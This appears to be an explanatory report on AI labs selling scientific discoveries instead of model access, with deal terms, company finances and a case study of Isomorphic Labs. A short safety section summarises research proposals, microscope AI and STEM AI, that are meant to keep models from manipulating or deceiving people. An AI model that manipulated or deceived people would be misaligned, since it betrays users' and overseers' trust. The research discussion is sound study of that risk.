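# Selling scientific discoveries instead of model access as a revenue model for AI labs

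## What it means for an AI lab to sell discoveries

An AI lab that sells discoveries trains a model, lets only its own staff use it, and earns money from what the model finds or designs, such as a molecule that might become a medicine, a new battery material, a pattern in patient data, or a profitable trade. The buyer gets the discovery but no access to the model. The largest labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, instead sell model access, meaning the right to use the model, and the customer keeps its output.

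### How a lab earns from access

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, describes how the company earns money from access to its models. People pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot, and companies pay for their staff to use it. Developers connect their programs to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. Advertising supports a free tier.

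This money comes in quickly and in large amounts. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calculates its yearly pace of sales by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-priced sales by 13, multiplying monthly subscriptions by 12, and adding the two, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). That method only makes sense for a business whose customers pay as they go. Anthropic's share prospectus shows revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, fourteen times the figure a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

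Friar describes the result as a loop in which computing power makes better models, better models bring in users, users bring revenue, and revenue buys more computing power. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue went from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Any substitute for selling access would also have to pay for more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, though a lab with no customers to serve would need less.

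### One molecule, four ways to be paid

Suppose a lab's unreleased model designs a molecule that blocks a protein involved in liver scarring. The lab has a contract chemist make the molecule, tests it on cells and then on mice, and finds that it works. The lab now has a drug candidate, a molecule worth developing as a medicine. Nearly all the expense is still to come, in toxicity studies, manufacturing and several rounds of human trials. Getting from research to approval in the United States often takes 12 to 15 years, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). Most candidates fail before approval. The sums that follow are invented to show the mechanics.

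The lab's simplest option is to sell the candidate. A drug company pays $100 million at signing and then owns the molecule. The drug company loses that money if the trials fail, and the lab gets nothing more even if the molecule becomes the best-selling liver drug in the world.

More often, the two sides agree on a licence. The drug company pays $50 million upfront and takes over development. It owes milestone payments only if the project advances: $25 million when the first patient takes a dose in year 2, $75 million when the final trials begin in year 6, $250 million on approval in year 10, and up to $650 million more if sales pass certain levels. It also owes a royalty of 8% of sales. The companies will announce a deal "worth up to $1.05 billion", which is the headline value. The two sides share the risk, since the drug company pays for the trials and most of the lab's price depends on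 how they turn out.

Or the lab can keep the molecule and develop it at its own cost. It then earns nothing from the molecule for years and has to hire people who know how to run trials. In return, it keeps all the sales revenue, or can sell the drug for much more once human data exist. Anthropic recently began doing this by buying Mithril Medicine, a one-person company whose muscular dystrophy projects became Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes, according to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. Mithril took one candidate from idea to mouse tests in under 18 months, and Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials in late 2028 at the earliest, according to 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*. Any approval would come years after that.

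The fourth route is a new company. The lab contributes the molecule, outside investors contribute cash, and the lab takes 40% of the shares. The investors' cash pays for the trials and never passes through the lab's accounts. As the company sells more shares to fund later trials, the lab's stake shrinks to, say, 20%. The lab gets money only when somebody buys the company or the lab's shares in it. If a drug company buys the company for $1.5 billion when the drug is approved, the lab gets $300 million.

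With one more assumption, that an internal programme costs $150 million by year 5 and $500 million by approval, the lab's position looks like this:

| Arrangement | Lab's total if trials fail in year 5 | Lab's total at approval in year 10 | Afterwards, on sales of $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | +$100 million | +$100 million | nothing |
| Licence | +$75 million | +$400 million | $80 million a year, plus any sales milestones |
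| Internal programme | −$150 million | −$500 million | $1 billion a year, before costs |
| New company | nothing | +$300 million | nothing |

A lab with a computing bill to pay this year will care most about the money it gets at signing, which only the sale and the licence provide. The licence that failed in year 5 paid about 7% of its headline value.

Some companies already make deals like this. Genentech, part of the Swiss drug company Roche, paid Earendil Labs $55 million upfront for cancer antibodies designed by Earendil's protein models, and could pay up to $1.5 billion more in milestone payments, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Roche's Genentech Pays $55M Upfront for Earendil's AI-Designed Bispecifics* (2026). Most of those antibodies were still designs on a computer. Earendil also remains responsible for discovery and early clinical work, so the upfront payment is partly for work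 it hasn't done yet.

The reported size of a deal can depend heavily on which figure a news report uses. In October 2026 the drug company AstraZeneca signed a deal with the AI biotech insitro. Wingrove's *AstraZeneca strikes $40 million AI drug discovery deal with insitro* (2026) puts it at $40 million, while pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* (2026) describes a $1.5 billion partnership, more than 37 times as much.

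AI may delay payment even further. In Life Science Leader's *When AI Changes A Deal*, lawyers at the firm Sidley see AI moving the risk in life-science acquisitions from early milestones to later validation. That seems right, because if models make promising molecules cheap to design, having one proves less, and a sensible buyer will wait to pay until the molecule has been tested in patients.

All four arrangements depend on the law stopping other people from copying the molecule. A patent does this for about twenty years from filing, but the owner must publish what the molecule is and how to make and use it. The owner does not have to publish the tool that found it, so a lab can patent its model's molecules and keep the model secret. US courts accept only human beings as inventors, which is a reason to keep chemists closely involved. A trade secret lasts as long as the owner can keep it,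 but it does not protect against a rival who finds the same thing independently or works it out from the product. Patents therefore suit pills, which any competent chemist can analyse, while secrecy suits trading strategies and a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A bare fact, such as which gene drives a disease, is hard to patent, and the lab loses control of it once it tells a customer.

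### Royalties on access, and money from investors

Two other kinds of income look like discovery revenue and often pass for it.

In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might cover a drug developer's costs of using its models and "get some royalty" on what the developer found. OpenAI had no such deals at the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). Friar had written a few weeks earlier that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and pricing by outcome would follow as AI moved into research. Albergotti (2026) rejects the royalty idea in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*. Whether or not it would work, it is still a sale of access, because the drug company's scientists would be using the model. OpenAI would be paid later, and would risk earning nothing if they found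 nothing. The arrangement resembles the licence above financially, but a subscription in terms of who can use the model. OpenAI's partnership with Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of obesity drugs, is also a sale of access, since Novo is using OpenAI's tools in its own research to look for its own drug candidates, as Kartal Allen (2026) describes in *Novo Nordisk and OpenAI forge alliance to drive speedy drug development*.

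Labs can also raise money from investors. According to Dogum, Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026. That is far more than any upfront payment mentioned so far, but none of it is revenue. Investors bought shares because they hope for discoveries and expect to get back more than they put in. Such money can keep a lab running for years without customers, but the lab still has to find out what its discoveries will sell for.

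### Why safety researchers take an interest

A lab that makes its money by selling access has to offer its best model to outside customers, and soon, because its rivals are doing the same. Friar's loop doesn't allow for a model that nobody outside the lab may use. If the money came from discoveries instead, a lab could afford to withhold a model it had doubts about. Most of the safety interest in this business model comes from that possibility.

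*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a similar but older and more radical proposal called microscope AI. Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, was uneasy that people worried about AI seemed to have accepted that somebody must build agents, systems that take actions in the world. He proposed that a lab could instead train a model, then examine its insides and learn from what it had learned. Google Translate gives you a translation, he explained, whereas a microscope would give you the knowledge of language inside the model. He credited the name to his colleague Nick Cammarata.

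Hubinger described a stricter version of the idea in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers first train a model purely to predict some data, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a network's internals) to check that it performs no optimisation, meaning no search for outputs that would achieve a goal. They then use the same tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make decisions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for training a network on a data set and then interpreting it to gain insight, with no check for optimisation. The paper cites early successes, such as chess concepts that researchers extracted from a model and taught to grandmasters, but adds that few scientists can do this yet, because it requires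 knowledge of machine learning, interpretability and the scientific field.

The attraction is that a model which nobody asks for advice has little chance to manipulate anyone. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the 2019 post, attributed the safety to a narrower property, which is that the model does not predict the effects of its own outputs. Hubinger's paper acknowledges that the first step may be impossible to carry out cleanly. A model with enough information about the world to predict the best action in some situation is probably already doing some optimisation to get the answer.

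The commercial difficulty is worse. Olah thought microscopes unlikely to compete with agents, and the 2020 paper calls this "perhaps the biggest question mark" over the proposal. Hubinger answered that human understanding might be enough when the aim is to make a few very good decisions, since a person can take part in each one. It would not be enough for large numbers of small decisions, where a person costs too much. But small jobs done in large numbers, such as fixing code or answering customers, are a large part of what subscribers and API customers now pay for. A lab that only studied its models would give up that income and still have to pay for training. It would need to sell what it learned from the models, or find other income that does not depend on serving them.

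Microscope AI requires more than keeping a model private. The lab must learn by studying the model's internals, without using its outputs. A lab that asks its private model for molecules is still using outputs, which it must either trust or test. Most discovery revenue so far has come from model outputs.

### Specialised models and frontier models

It has also come mostly from specialised models, which learn from one kind of scientific data, such as protein structures, and produce one kind of answer. Earendil's antibody models are an example. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time, and it can do scientific work along with many other tasks. According to 龙, Mithril's founder used Claude to handle contracts, shipping and experiments with 11 outside laboratories, which a protein model could not have done.

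Specialised and frontier models differ in cost and in the harm they could do outside a lab's control. A specialised model is cheap enough that a few good licences might pay for it. A model that designs biological molecules has its own dangers, but it cannot write malware or trick an employee into revealing a password. The safety argument for keeping models unreleased is mainly about frontier models, which cost far more. A biotech that does well by licensing molecules from a private protein model therefore shows that the contracts work, but provides little evidence about whether OpenAI could support itself that way. Specialised models also need not be closed. Boltz, a company with open-source models of biological molecules, has paying customers whose usage grew fifty-fold between June and November 2026, according to Dogum.

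Hubinger's 2020 paper describes a proposal that falls between the two, which he calls STEM AI. A powerful model would train only on science, engineering and mathematics, so that it never learns enough about people to deceive them well. He thought the economic gains from such a model could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. He worried that it would speed up technology, including the building of more AI, without helping to make AI safe.

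### Three tests

The companies that have tried something like this differ so much that their announcements are hard to compare. Three questions make it possible.

Revenue from selling discoveries is the cash received from sale prices, upfront payments, royalties and milestones that a project has reached. It excludes a deal's headline value and money from investors. Genentech's $55 million equals about fifteen hours of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

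Time to revenue runs from when work on the model or the company began to when the money came in. Selling model access is a hard standard to match, because a lab can bill for a new model in the week it goes on sale.

A model stayed closed if only its developer could run it. It doesn't qualify if outsiders could download the weights or query it through an interface, even if only a few could do so, and however they paid. Since a lab can sell access to one model and hold back another, this test applies to the model that made the discovery.

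## AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs

Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs in London in 2021 to build a business on AlphaFold, a family of protein models from its AI lab DeepMind. Demis Hassabis runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic. Isomorphic keeps its current model private, and drug companies pay for the molecules it designs. That makes it a fairly pure seller of discoveries, although investors have so far funded nearly all its spending.

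DeepMind gave away the version of AlphaFold that won a Nobel Prize. Each later system has been harder for outsiders to use, as the predictions came closer to something a drug company would pay for.

### What the models predict

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. Most medicines work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface, and changing what it does. A chemist who wants to block a protein therefore needs to know its shape. For decades the only reliable way to determine it was by experiment, which could take months or years.

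AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence alone. Hassabis and his DeepMind colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for this work (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic jointly released in May 2024, predicts how molecules join together. Given a protein and a possible drug, it predicts where the drug sits and how the two fit. It can also predict how proteins fit with DNA or RNA. It gives each prediction a confidence score, and Jumper told Fortune (2024) that high scores had so far corresponded to accurate predictions. The model was still weak on proteins that take a definite shape only when another molecule is present.

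The newest system is the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), which the company announced in February 2026. It predicts complexes too, and adds the ability to find pockets on a protein from the amino acid sequence alone and to estimate binding affinity, which is how strongly a molecule attaches to its target.

Binding affinity is the most valuable of these predictions to a drug company. In the invented example of the liver-scarring protein, AlphaFold 2 would give a chemist the protein's shape with nothing attached to it, and AlphaFold 3 would show how a proposed molecule fits. But thousands of molecules may seem to fit, and the chemist may have the budget to make only fifty, so she needs to rank them by how tightly they are likely to bind. A molecule that binds tightly can work at a low dose, which leaves less of it free to attach to other proteins and cause side effects. Fortune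 (2026) cites an estimate of 10^60 possible compounds, so no laboratory can get far by simply making and testing them.

A good ranking replaces laboratory work that drug companies already pay for. A protein's shape is further from a finished drug, and once it is in a free database, every competitor has it.

A medicine has to do more than bind tightly to its target. The body has to absorb it, it must not poison the patient, and the protein it blocks has to matter in the disease. Even if IsoDDE predicted binding correctly every time, most of its molecules could still fail.

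### Who could use each model

AlphaFold 2 was fully open source, according to an Endpoints News report reposted by Patsnap Synapse, so anyone, including drug companies, could download and run it. DeepMind also put predicted protein structures in a free database, which Isomorphic Labs says over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used.

Buntz (2026) notes in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to 'solve all disease'* that DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* but restricted access to the code. At first, scientists could use the model only through a free web server, and only for non-commercial research. In April 2025, DeepMind and Isomorphic also made it available through Google Cloud, again for non-commercial use, according to NBC Philadelphia. A university could use AlphaFold 3 to study a disease, but a drug company that wanted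 to design a product with it had to go to Isomorphic.

Isomorphic offers no server for IsoDDE and has not published its code or method. Its president, Max Jaderberg, said in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* that the company has no plans to reveal how the system works. He said only that the gains came from a combination of computing power, data and algorithms.

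This only partly resembles the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Buntz compares it. Those labs keep the weights of their frontier models secret but let anyone query the models for a fee. Outsiders can't query IsoDDE at any price, so it passes the test of a closed model, which Claude, GPT, and AlphaFold 2 and 3 all fail.

The reason for the secrecy seems to be commercial. Endpoints describes a trend of AI biotechs becoming more protective as competition has grown, and lists other recent models that have been kept private: Chai-2 from Chai Discovery, JAM from Nabla Bio and NeuralPLexer3 from Iambic. Secrecy also protects Isomorphic's business, because a drug company that could run IsoDDE on its own computers would have little reason to hire Isomorphic for one target after another.

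Restricting AlphaFold 3 gave Isomorphic only a limited lead. Buntz writes that by May 2026 several open models, including Boltz-2, Chai-1, OpenFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, roughly matched AlphaFold 3 on standard tests of how drugs fit proteins. Scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Boltz-2, which could estimate binding affinity in 2025, before Isomorphic announced that it could do so. But Isomorphic had moved on to IsoDDE by the time the open models caught up with AlphaFold 3.

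### How well IsoDDE does

Isomorphic Labs' 27-page technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), presents results on fit, antibodies and binding affinity.

The benchmark for fit, Runs N' Poses, sorts its test cases by how closely each resembles the training data, to check whether models have learned how molecules behave or only memorised examples. On the cases least like the training data, IsoDDE succeeded 50% of the time and AlphaFold 3 succeeded 23% of the time, according to Patsnap Synapse. Performance on these cases matters commercially because a new drug programme often starts with a protein that few people have studied.

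Cryptic pockets are a hard case for prediction because they open only when a molecule is in them, so a chemist looking at the bare protein would not see them. In one of Isomorphic's examples, IsoDDE correctly predicted how an inhibitor sits in a cryptic pocket on NKG2D, an immune system protein, while AlphaFold 3 failed.

Antibodies are large proteins that attach to one specific target, and medicines based on them have tens of billions in annual sales. Isomorphic reports that on 334 unfamiliar pairs of antibody and target, IsoDDE made high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2. The second figure mostly reflects how badly Boltz-2 did. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, Boltz-2 must have made high-quality predictions in at most about 5% of cases. On a different antibody test, from the FoldBench collection, Buntz gives about 76% for IsoDDE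 and 48% for AlphaFold 3, a solid but smaller lead.

For binding affinity, the method to beat is free-energy perturbation, a physics simulation that calculates how tightly a molecule binds by modelling its atoms. It is accurate but slow, and somebody has to prepare a detailed structure of the protein first. Clinical Laboratory International gives the scores as correlations between predicted and measured binding, where 1 would be a perfect match:

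| Test | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FEP+ 4 | 0.85 | 0.78 (FEP+, a commercial physics simulation) |
| OpenFE | 0.73 | 0.72 (FEP+) |
| CASP16 | 0.75 | 0.65 (next best approach) |

The OpenFE result is effectively a tie. A tie would still be useful to a drug company if, as Isomorphic says, IsoDDE takes a fraction of the time and cost of a simulation. A chemist with the time and money to simulate a few hundred molecules could then screen far more with IsoDDE.

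### Doubts from outside

Outside scientists were mostly impressed by IsoDDE and annoyed by how little Isomorphic had disclosed about it. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, called it an advance "on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that "the problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details." James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, thought other groups would need time, and probably hints about Isomorphic's methods, to catch up.

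Pat Walters, who has long worked in computational drug design, raised the most serious technical doubt about IsoDDE's results. Researchers train a model on one part of their data and test it on another. If the same or closely related molecules appear in both parts, the model can score well by memorising answers. Walters told Endpoints that this happens very easily with models that predict how active a molecule is, and that Isomorphic had not described how it split its data. His objection matters most for binding affinity, the most commercially important result. There IsoDDE was compared with physics simulation, which works from the forces between atoms and leaves far less room for memorisation, so overlap between the training and test data would favour IsoDDE.

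Ramy Farid, chief executive of Schrödinger, made a similar complaint. He said the report left out too much about how Isomorphic made its comparisons with physics-based methods and "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions". Farid has an obvious interest because Schrödinger sells FEP+, the software that IsoDDE beat, but his complaint about the missing details may still be valid.

Observers also disagree about where the improvement came from. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had worked hard to form partnerships with drug companies and possibly gain access to their private data on protein structures. Outsiders cannot tell how much such data helped. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2 and now runs the company Boltz, doubts that it was essential, because his own team was still getting large gains from public data. Corso also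 has a commercial interest in the question. The answer strongly affects how long Isomorphic can charge for its secret, because a lead based on private data could last for years, while one based on clever use of public data will probably disappear as AlphaFold 3's did.

Outsiders cannot run the model to settle any of this. *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, a blog post by a researcher in the field, makes the same point and predicts that other industry labs will now feel freer to withhold their software. Even access to the model described in the report might not be enough, because Jaderberg says the company has built other versions with different data for uses including its work with partners.

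A customer that buys molecules can judge a design without knowing what produced it, by having the molecule made and measuring how tightly it binds. Novartis had a year of such experience with Isomorphic before it decided to buy more. That decision is modest evidence, and it predates IsoDDE's announcement, but it comes from a customer with its own laboratories and money at stake.

### The four partnerships

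Isomorphic signed its first two deals in the last quarter of 2023 and announced them on 7 January 2024. The American drug company Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and promised up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments. Novartis, a Swiss drug company, paid $37.5 million upfront and promised up to $1.2 billion. Both deals are for small-molecule drugs, which are usually taken as pills, and cover several undisclosed targets. Isomorphic Labs (2024) put the combined potential value at nearly $3 billion and said that royalties on any future sales would be additional.

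In February 2025 Novartis added up to three research programmes to its agreement. Isomorphic Labs (2025) said the financial terms were the same as in the original deal and published no new upfront figure.

Johnson & Johnson, another American drug company, became the third partner in January 2026, also without published figures.

The fourth is MSD, the American company Merck's name outside North America. Isomorphic announced that deal two days after closing its $5 billion funding round (TrustList, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5 billion Series C*). It covers a single cancer target. According to Robinson's *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (2026), which gives no price, Isomorphic will run the predictions and deliver molecular designs, and MSD will contribute some of its own data and its experience in developing drugs.

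The MSD deal is the clearest case of selling discoveries among the four, since MSD receives designs and Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE. Reports of the first two deals are vaguer. BioSpace writes that Lilly and Novartis want to use Isomorphic's engine to design drugs, which could describe buying either discoveries or model access. But the payments are structured like those for a licensed discovery.

Only the first two deals have public prices. Their upfront payments total $82.5 million, or 2.8% of their combined headline value of about $2.98 billion. The other $2.9 billion depends on milestones. Earendil's deal with Genentech paid a slightly higher share upfront, at 3.5%. Isomorphic may have since collected some milestone payments for early laboratory work.

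Partners may contribute data as well as money. It is unclear from the public terms whether Isomorphic may train on the data that MSD supplies. If it may, the deal improves the model as well as paying for its use, and the next partner gets a better service. Drug companies guard such data closely, so permission to train on it would be a valuable concession.

### Who has paid the bills

Isomorphic's British accounts are less flattering than its deal announcements. For 2023 it reported no turnover, according to Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024), but recorded $583,000 of operating income connected to the Lilly and Novartis deals. It spent £49 million on research and development, up from £12 million the year before, as its staff grew from 43 to 71. Its loss after tax was £60 million.

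Isomorphic had lost less in 2021 and 2022, £2.4 million and £16.9 million respectively, according to a start-up database entry titled *Isomorphic Labs*. Its losses over its first three years totaled about £79 million. The two upfront payments, worth roughly £65 million when Isomorphic announced them, would have covered about thirteen months of losses at the 2023 rate.

Endole's *Isomorphic Labs Limited*, a summary of the filed accounts, gives the company's balance sheet for 2024 but not its turnover or profit. Net assets, what the company owned minus what it owed, rose by £110 million during the year. Sifted reports that Alphabet put in £182 million that August. If that was the only new capital, the company lost roughly £72 million in 2024. That estimate is net of any Lilly and Novartis money the company counted as income that year. Accounting rules usually spread an upfront payment over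 the years of work it pays for, so a company can receive the cash well before it records the income.

Costs have certainly risen since. Isomorphic had 125 employees in 2024 and more than 300 by February 2026. The money for them came from selling shares:

| When | Who paid | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Lilly | $45 million | drug designs |
| January 2024 | Novartis | $37.5 million | drug designs |
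| August 2024 | Alphabet | £182 million | shares |
| March 2025 | Thrive Capital, GV and Alphabet | $600 million | shares |
| May 2026 | Thrive Capital, Alphabet, MGX, Temasek and others | $2.1 billion | shares |
| November 2026 | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital, Alphabet and others | $5 billion | shares |

The last three rows total $7.7 billion, or $93 for every dollar of disclosed upfront cash. At 4% interest, the latest $5 billion would earn Isomorphic $200 million a year, more than twice what Lilly and Novartis paid at signing.

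Isomorphic Labs (2025) called the $600 million its first external round, but a good part of the money in all three rounds may be Alphabet's own. Alphabet took part in each round, and its venture funds GV and CapitalG also invested, with CapitalG joining in the two later rounds. Nobody has published how much each investor put in, and Isomorphic has not disclosed its valuation.

*AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the two rounds of 2026 were the largest in biotech that year and that the second came during a sell-off in technology shares. Investors evidently value something beyond the partners' upfront payments, probably the chance of a drug as successful as Keytruda, MSD's best-known product. Keytruda, a cancer treatment, brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A 5% royalty on a drug like that would be worth around $1.7 billion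 a year, and Isomorphic would keep far more of the sales if it owned the drug outright. One success on that scale would pay back the $7.7 billion within a few years. Almost no drugs sell that well, but an investor with stakes in many companies can afford to bet on one.

Isomorphic has been able to keep its model closed because its investors have been willing to wait for returns. Alphabet can wait longer than most because it makes its money from advertising and cloud computing. It also already sells access to Gemini, Google DeepMind's frontier model, so it never had to choose between selling access and selling discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent company, and if either gave up its subscribers, it would need investors to replace that income every year.

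It would also need much larger sums. IsoDDE is a specialised system, and the whole company spent £49 million on research and development in 2023, far less than frontier models cost. Isomorphic Labs (2026) now says that it combines its simulation models with proprietary agents that reason about biological systems. That sounds closer to what a general-purpose model does, so the gap between the two kinds of system may be narrowing. But its partners still pay for molecules, and the benchmark results are all about molecules.

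### Waiting for the first patient

Hassabis originally said that Isomorphic's first human trials would begin by the end of 2025. In July of that year, Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, said that it was hiring staff for trials and "getting very close" (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*). At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis moved the expected date to the end of 2026.

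Hassabis told Endpoints that he had misspoken, and that 2025 was the date by which Isomorphic would choose its first candidate for preclinical work, the safety studies that come before human trials. Jaderberg, who has since become president, said in February 2026 that there were no delays. If so, Murdoch's "very close" looks optimistic, since by Isomorphic's own account the first trial was more than a year away when he said it.

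Buntz reports that nobody had taken an Isomorphic drug by May 2026. The company then had 17 programmes in cancer, immune disorders and heart disease. On 17 November, more than five and a half years after its founding, it announced positive preclinical results, but Hassabis still spoke of driving the first programmes "towards clinical trials".

That is not slow by industry standards. Hassabis hopes to cut the stage before preclinical work from an average of five years to two, according to Sifted. If Isomorphic had managed that on the targets Lilly and Novartis chose at the start of 2024, it would have had drug candidates in early 2026, and trials in patients might begin in about 2027. Approval would come years later, if at all, since perhaps one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. Any royalties would then arrive in the 2030s.

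Isomorphic's internal programmes could bring in money sooner. The company plans to take these drugs through early human trials and then license them to larger companies, Nolan writes. Because the drugs would come with human data, the licences should bring much bigger upfront payments than Lilly and Novartis made. Isomorphic can't sell a licence on those terms until it has given a drug to its first patient.

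## Earlier AI drug companies: what was announced and what was paid

Isomorphic has not yet treated a patient, but several older AI drug companies have, and three of them have published detailed financial accounts. Recursion sells partnerships to drug companies and runs its own trials. Insilico Medicine designs drug candidates and licenses them out. Schrödinger sells software and uses it to find drugs itself, so its accounts show both kinds of income within one firm.

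### Recursion and Exscientia

Recursion, based in Salt Lake City, photographs huge numbers of cells. Its robots switch off one gene at a time or add a drug, and it uses models to find which changes make cells look alike. The company calls the resulting catalogue a phenomap. If switching off a gene makes healthy cells look diseased, and a drug makes them look healthy again, that drug might treat the disease. In November 2024 Recursion acquired Exscientia, an Oxford company that uses models to design molecules.

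Recursion (2026) reported revenue of $74.7 million for 2025, nearly all of it from partners. It recorded $71 million in costs against that revenue, which left less than $4 million for its other expenses, including $475.3 million of research and development. Its net loss for the year was $644.8 million.

The cash figures are worse, because much of the revenue was money that partners had paid in earlier years. In 2025 partners paid Recursion $37 million, while the company spent $399 million on its operations. It raised $522 million that year, mainly by selling shares. In the first half of 2026 partners paid $4 million and the company spent $191 million, according to the second-quarter results it published in August (Recursion, 2026).

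In November 2025, Recursion said it was well on track to receive more than $100 million in milestone payments by the end of 2026 (Recursion, 2025). Between October 2025 and October 2026, it disclosed about $47 million in payments, including $10 million from the French drug company Sanofi (Insider Monkey, *Recursion (RXRX) Enters New Growth Phase as Sanofi Kicks Off Drug Collab*, 2026).

Recursion says it has received more than $500 million from partners over its history. That includes payments to Exscientia before the two companies merged, such as the $100 million Sanofi paid on signing in 2022. By June 2026, Recursion had accumulated $2.3 billion in losses.

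Recursion's largest partnership is with Roche and Genentech, who paid $150 million upfront in 2021. They have since paid $30 million for each of two phenomaps of brain cells, one of neurons and one of microglia, the brain's immune cells. In 2026 Genentech picked a first drug target from this work and started a programme on it. Recursion's running total for the partnership rose by $3 million between its February and August reports, so the partners have apparently paid about that much for the discovery, compared with $60 million for the map data. Recursion could receive more than $300 million more if the target leads to a successful drug.

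Recursion keeps its maps and most of its models private, although it helped MIT develop Boltz-2 and release it openly. It may also pay for other companies' models. One of its newer tools combines its maps with what the company calls "frontier AI reasoning" to suggest drug targets, and Recursion probably didn't train a frontier model itself.

### What became of their drugs

Human trials come in three phases. Phase 1 tests a drug's safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 checks this in hundreds or thousands of patients before a regulator decides whether to approve the drug.

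Recursion's lead drug used to be REC-994, for a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. In its phase 2 trial, 62 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The drug seemed safe, and on brain scans the higher dose appeared to shrink the clusters, but this apparent effect faded when patients took the drug for longer. In May 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, along with a drug for a rare tumour disorder and another for a gut infection. It also paused a cancer drug, REC-4539, but has since put it back in its plans, with the first human data due in late 2027.

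Exscientia's drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, DSP-1181, took less than a year to design and was publicized as the first AI-designed drug to reach humans when it entered trials in 2020. Exscientia's partner, Sumitomo, dropped it after phase 1.

The merged company's most advanced drug is now REC-4881, for familial adenomatous polyposis (FAP), an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps, some of which eventually become cancerous. The molecule came from the Japanese drug company Takeda and was not designed by AI, but Recursion identified it through its screens as a possible treatment for FAP (Buntz, 2025, *Recursion’s AI-selected MEK drug cuts FAP polyp burden in small trial*). Twelve patients aged 55 or over took it daily for twelve weeks. Nine ended with a smaller total mass of polyps, and the median reduction was 43%. Twelve weeks after treatment stopped, nine of the eleven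 patients whom doctors could still assess had a smaller polyp mass than before treatment.

Polyps in FAP rarely shrink unaided, so this is encouraging. But the trial was tiny and had no placebo group, so Recursion had to compare its results with other patients' medical records. About one patient in six had a severe side effect. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed on the design of a phase 3 trial, which should start in the second half of 2027, according to Griffith's *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design* (2026). The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026) reports that the company raised another $200 million in October and expects its cash to last into 2029. The phase 3 trial may not have finished by then.

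### Insilico Medicine

Insilico designs a molecule, tests it in animals and sometimes in early human trials, and then licenses the rights. In 2023 the American cancer company Exelixis paid $80 million upfront for a molecule that was ready for its first human trial. The Italian drug company Menarini paid $12 million upfront for one cancer candidate in 2024 and $20 million for another in 2025. Insilico announced the two Menarini deals as worth more than $500 million and $550 million, so the upfront payments were about 3% of the announced value.

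Exelixis paid $80 million for a single molecule, nearly as much as Isomorphic received from Lilly and Novartis together. That molecule had already passed its animal safety studies, while the ones Isomorphic's partners were paying for did not exist yet.

Insilico's listing prospectus reports 2024 revenue of $85.8 million, mostly from licences and discovery work, and research spending of about $92 million. Revenue nearly covered research spending, whereas at Recursion in 2025 it covered less than a sixth. Insilico's revenue then fell to about $27 million in the first half of 2025, from about $60 million a year earlier. Whether Insilico has a good year depends on one or two signings, and the company can't control when they happen.

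Insilico also raised about $293 million from investors when it listed shares in Hong Kong in December 2025, Dogum reports, with Lilly among the main buyers. In June 2026 it announced a partnership with the Korean company SK Biopharmaceuticals with a potential value of more than $2.5 billion. Insilico licenses its Pharma.AI software to other companies, so its tools do not count as a closed model.

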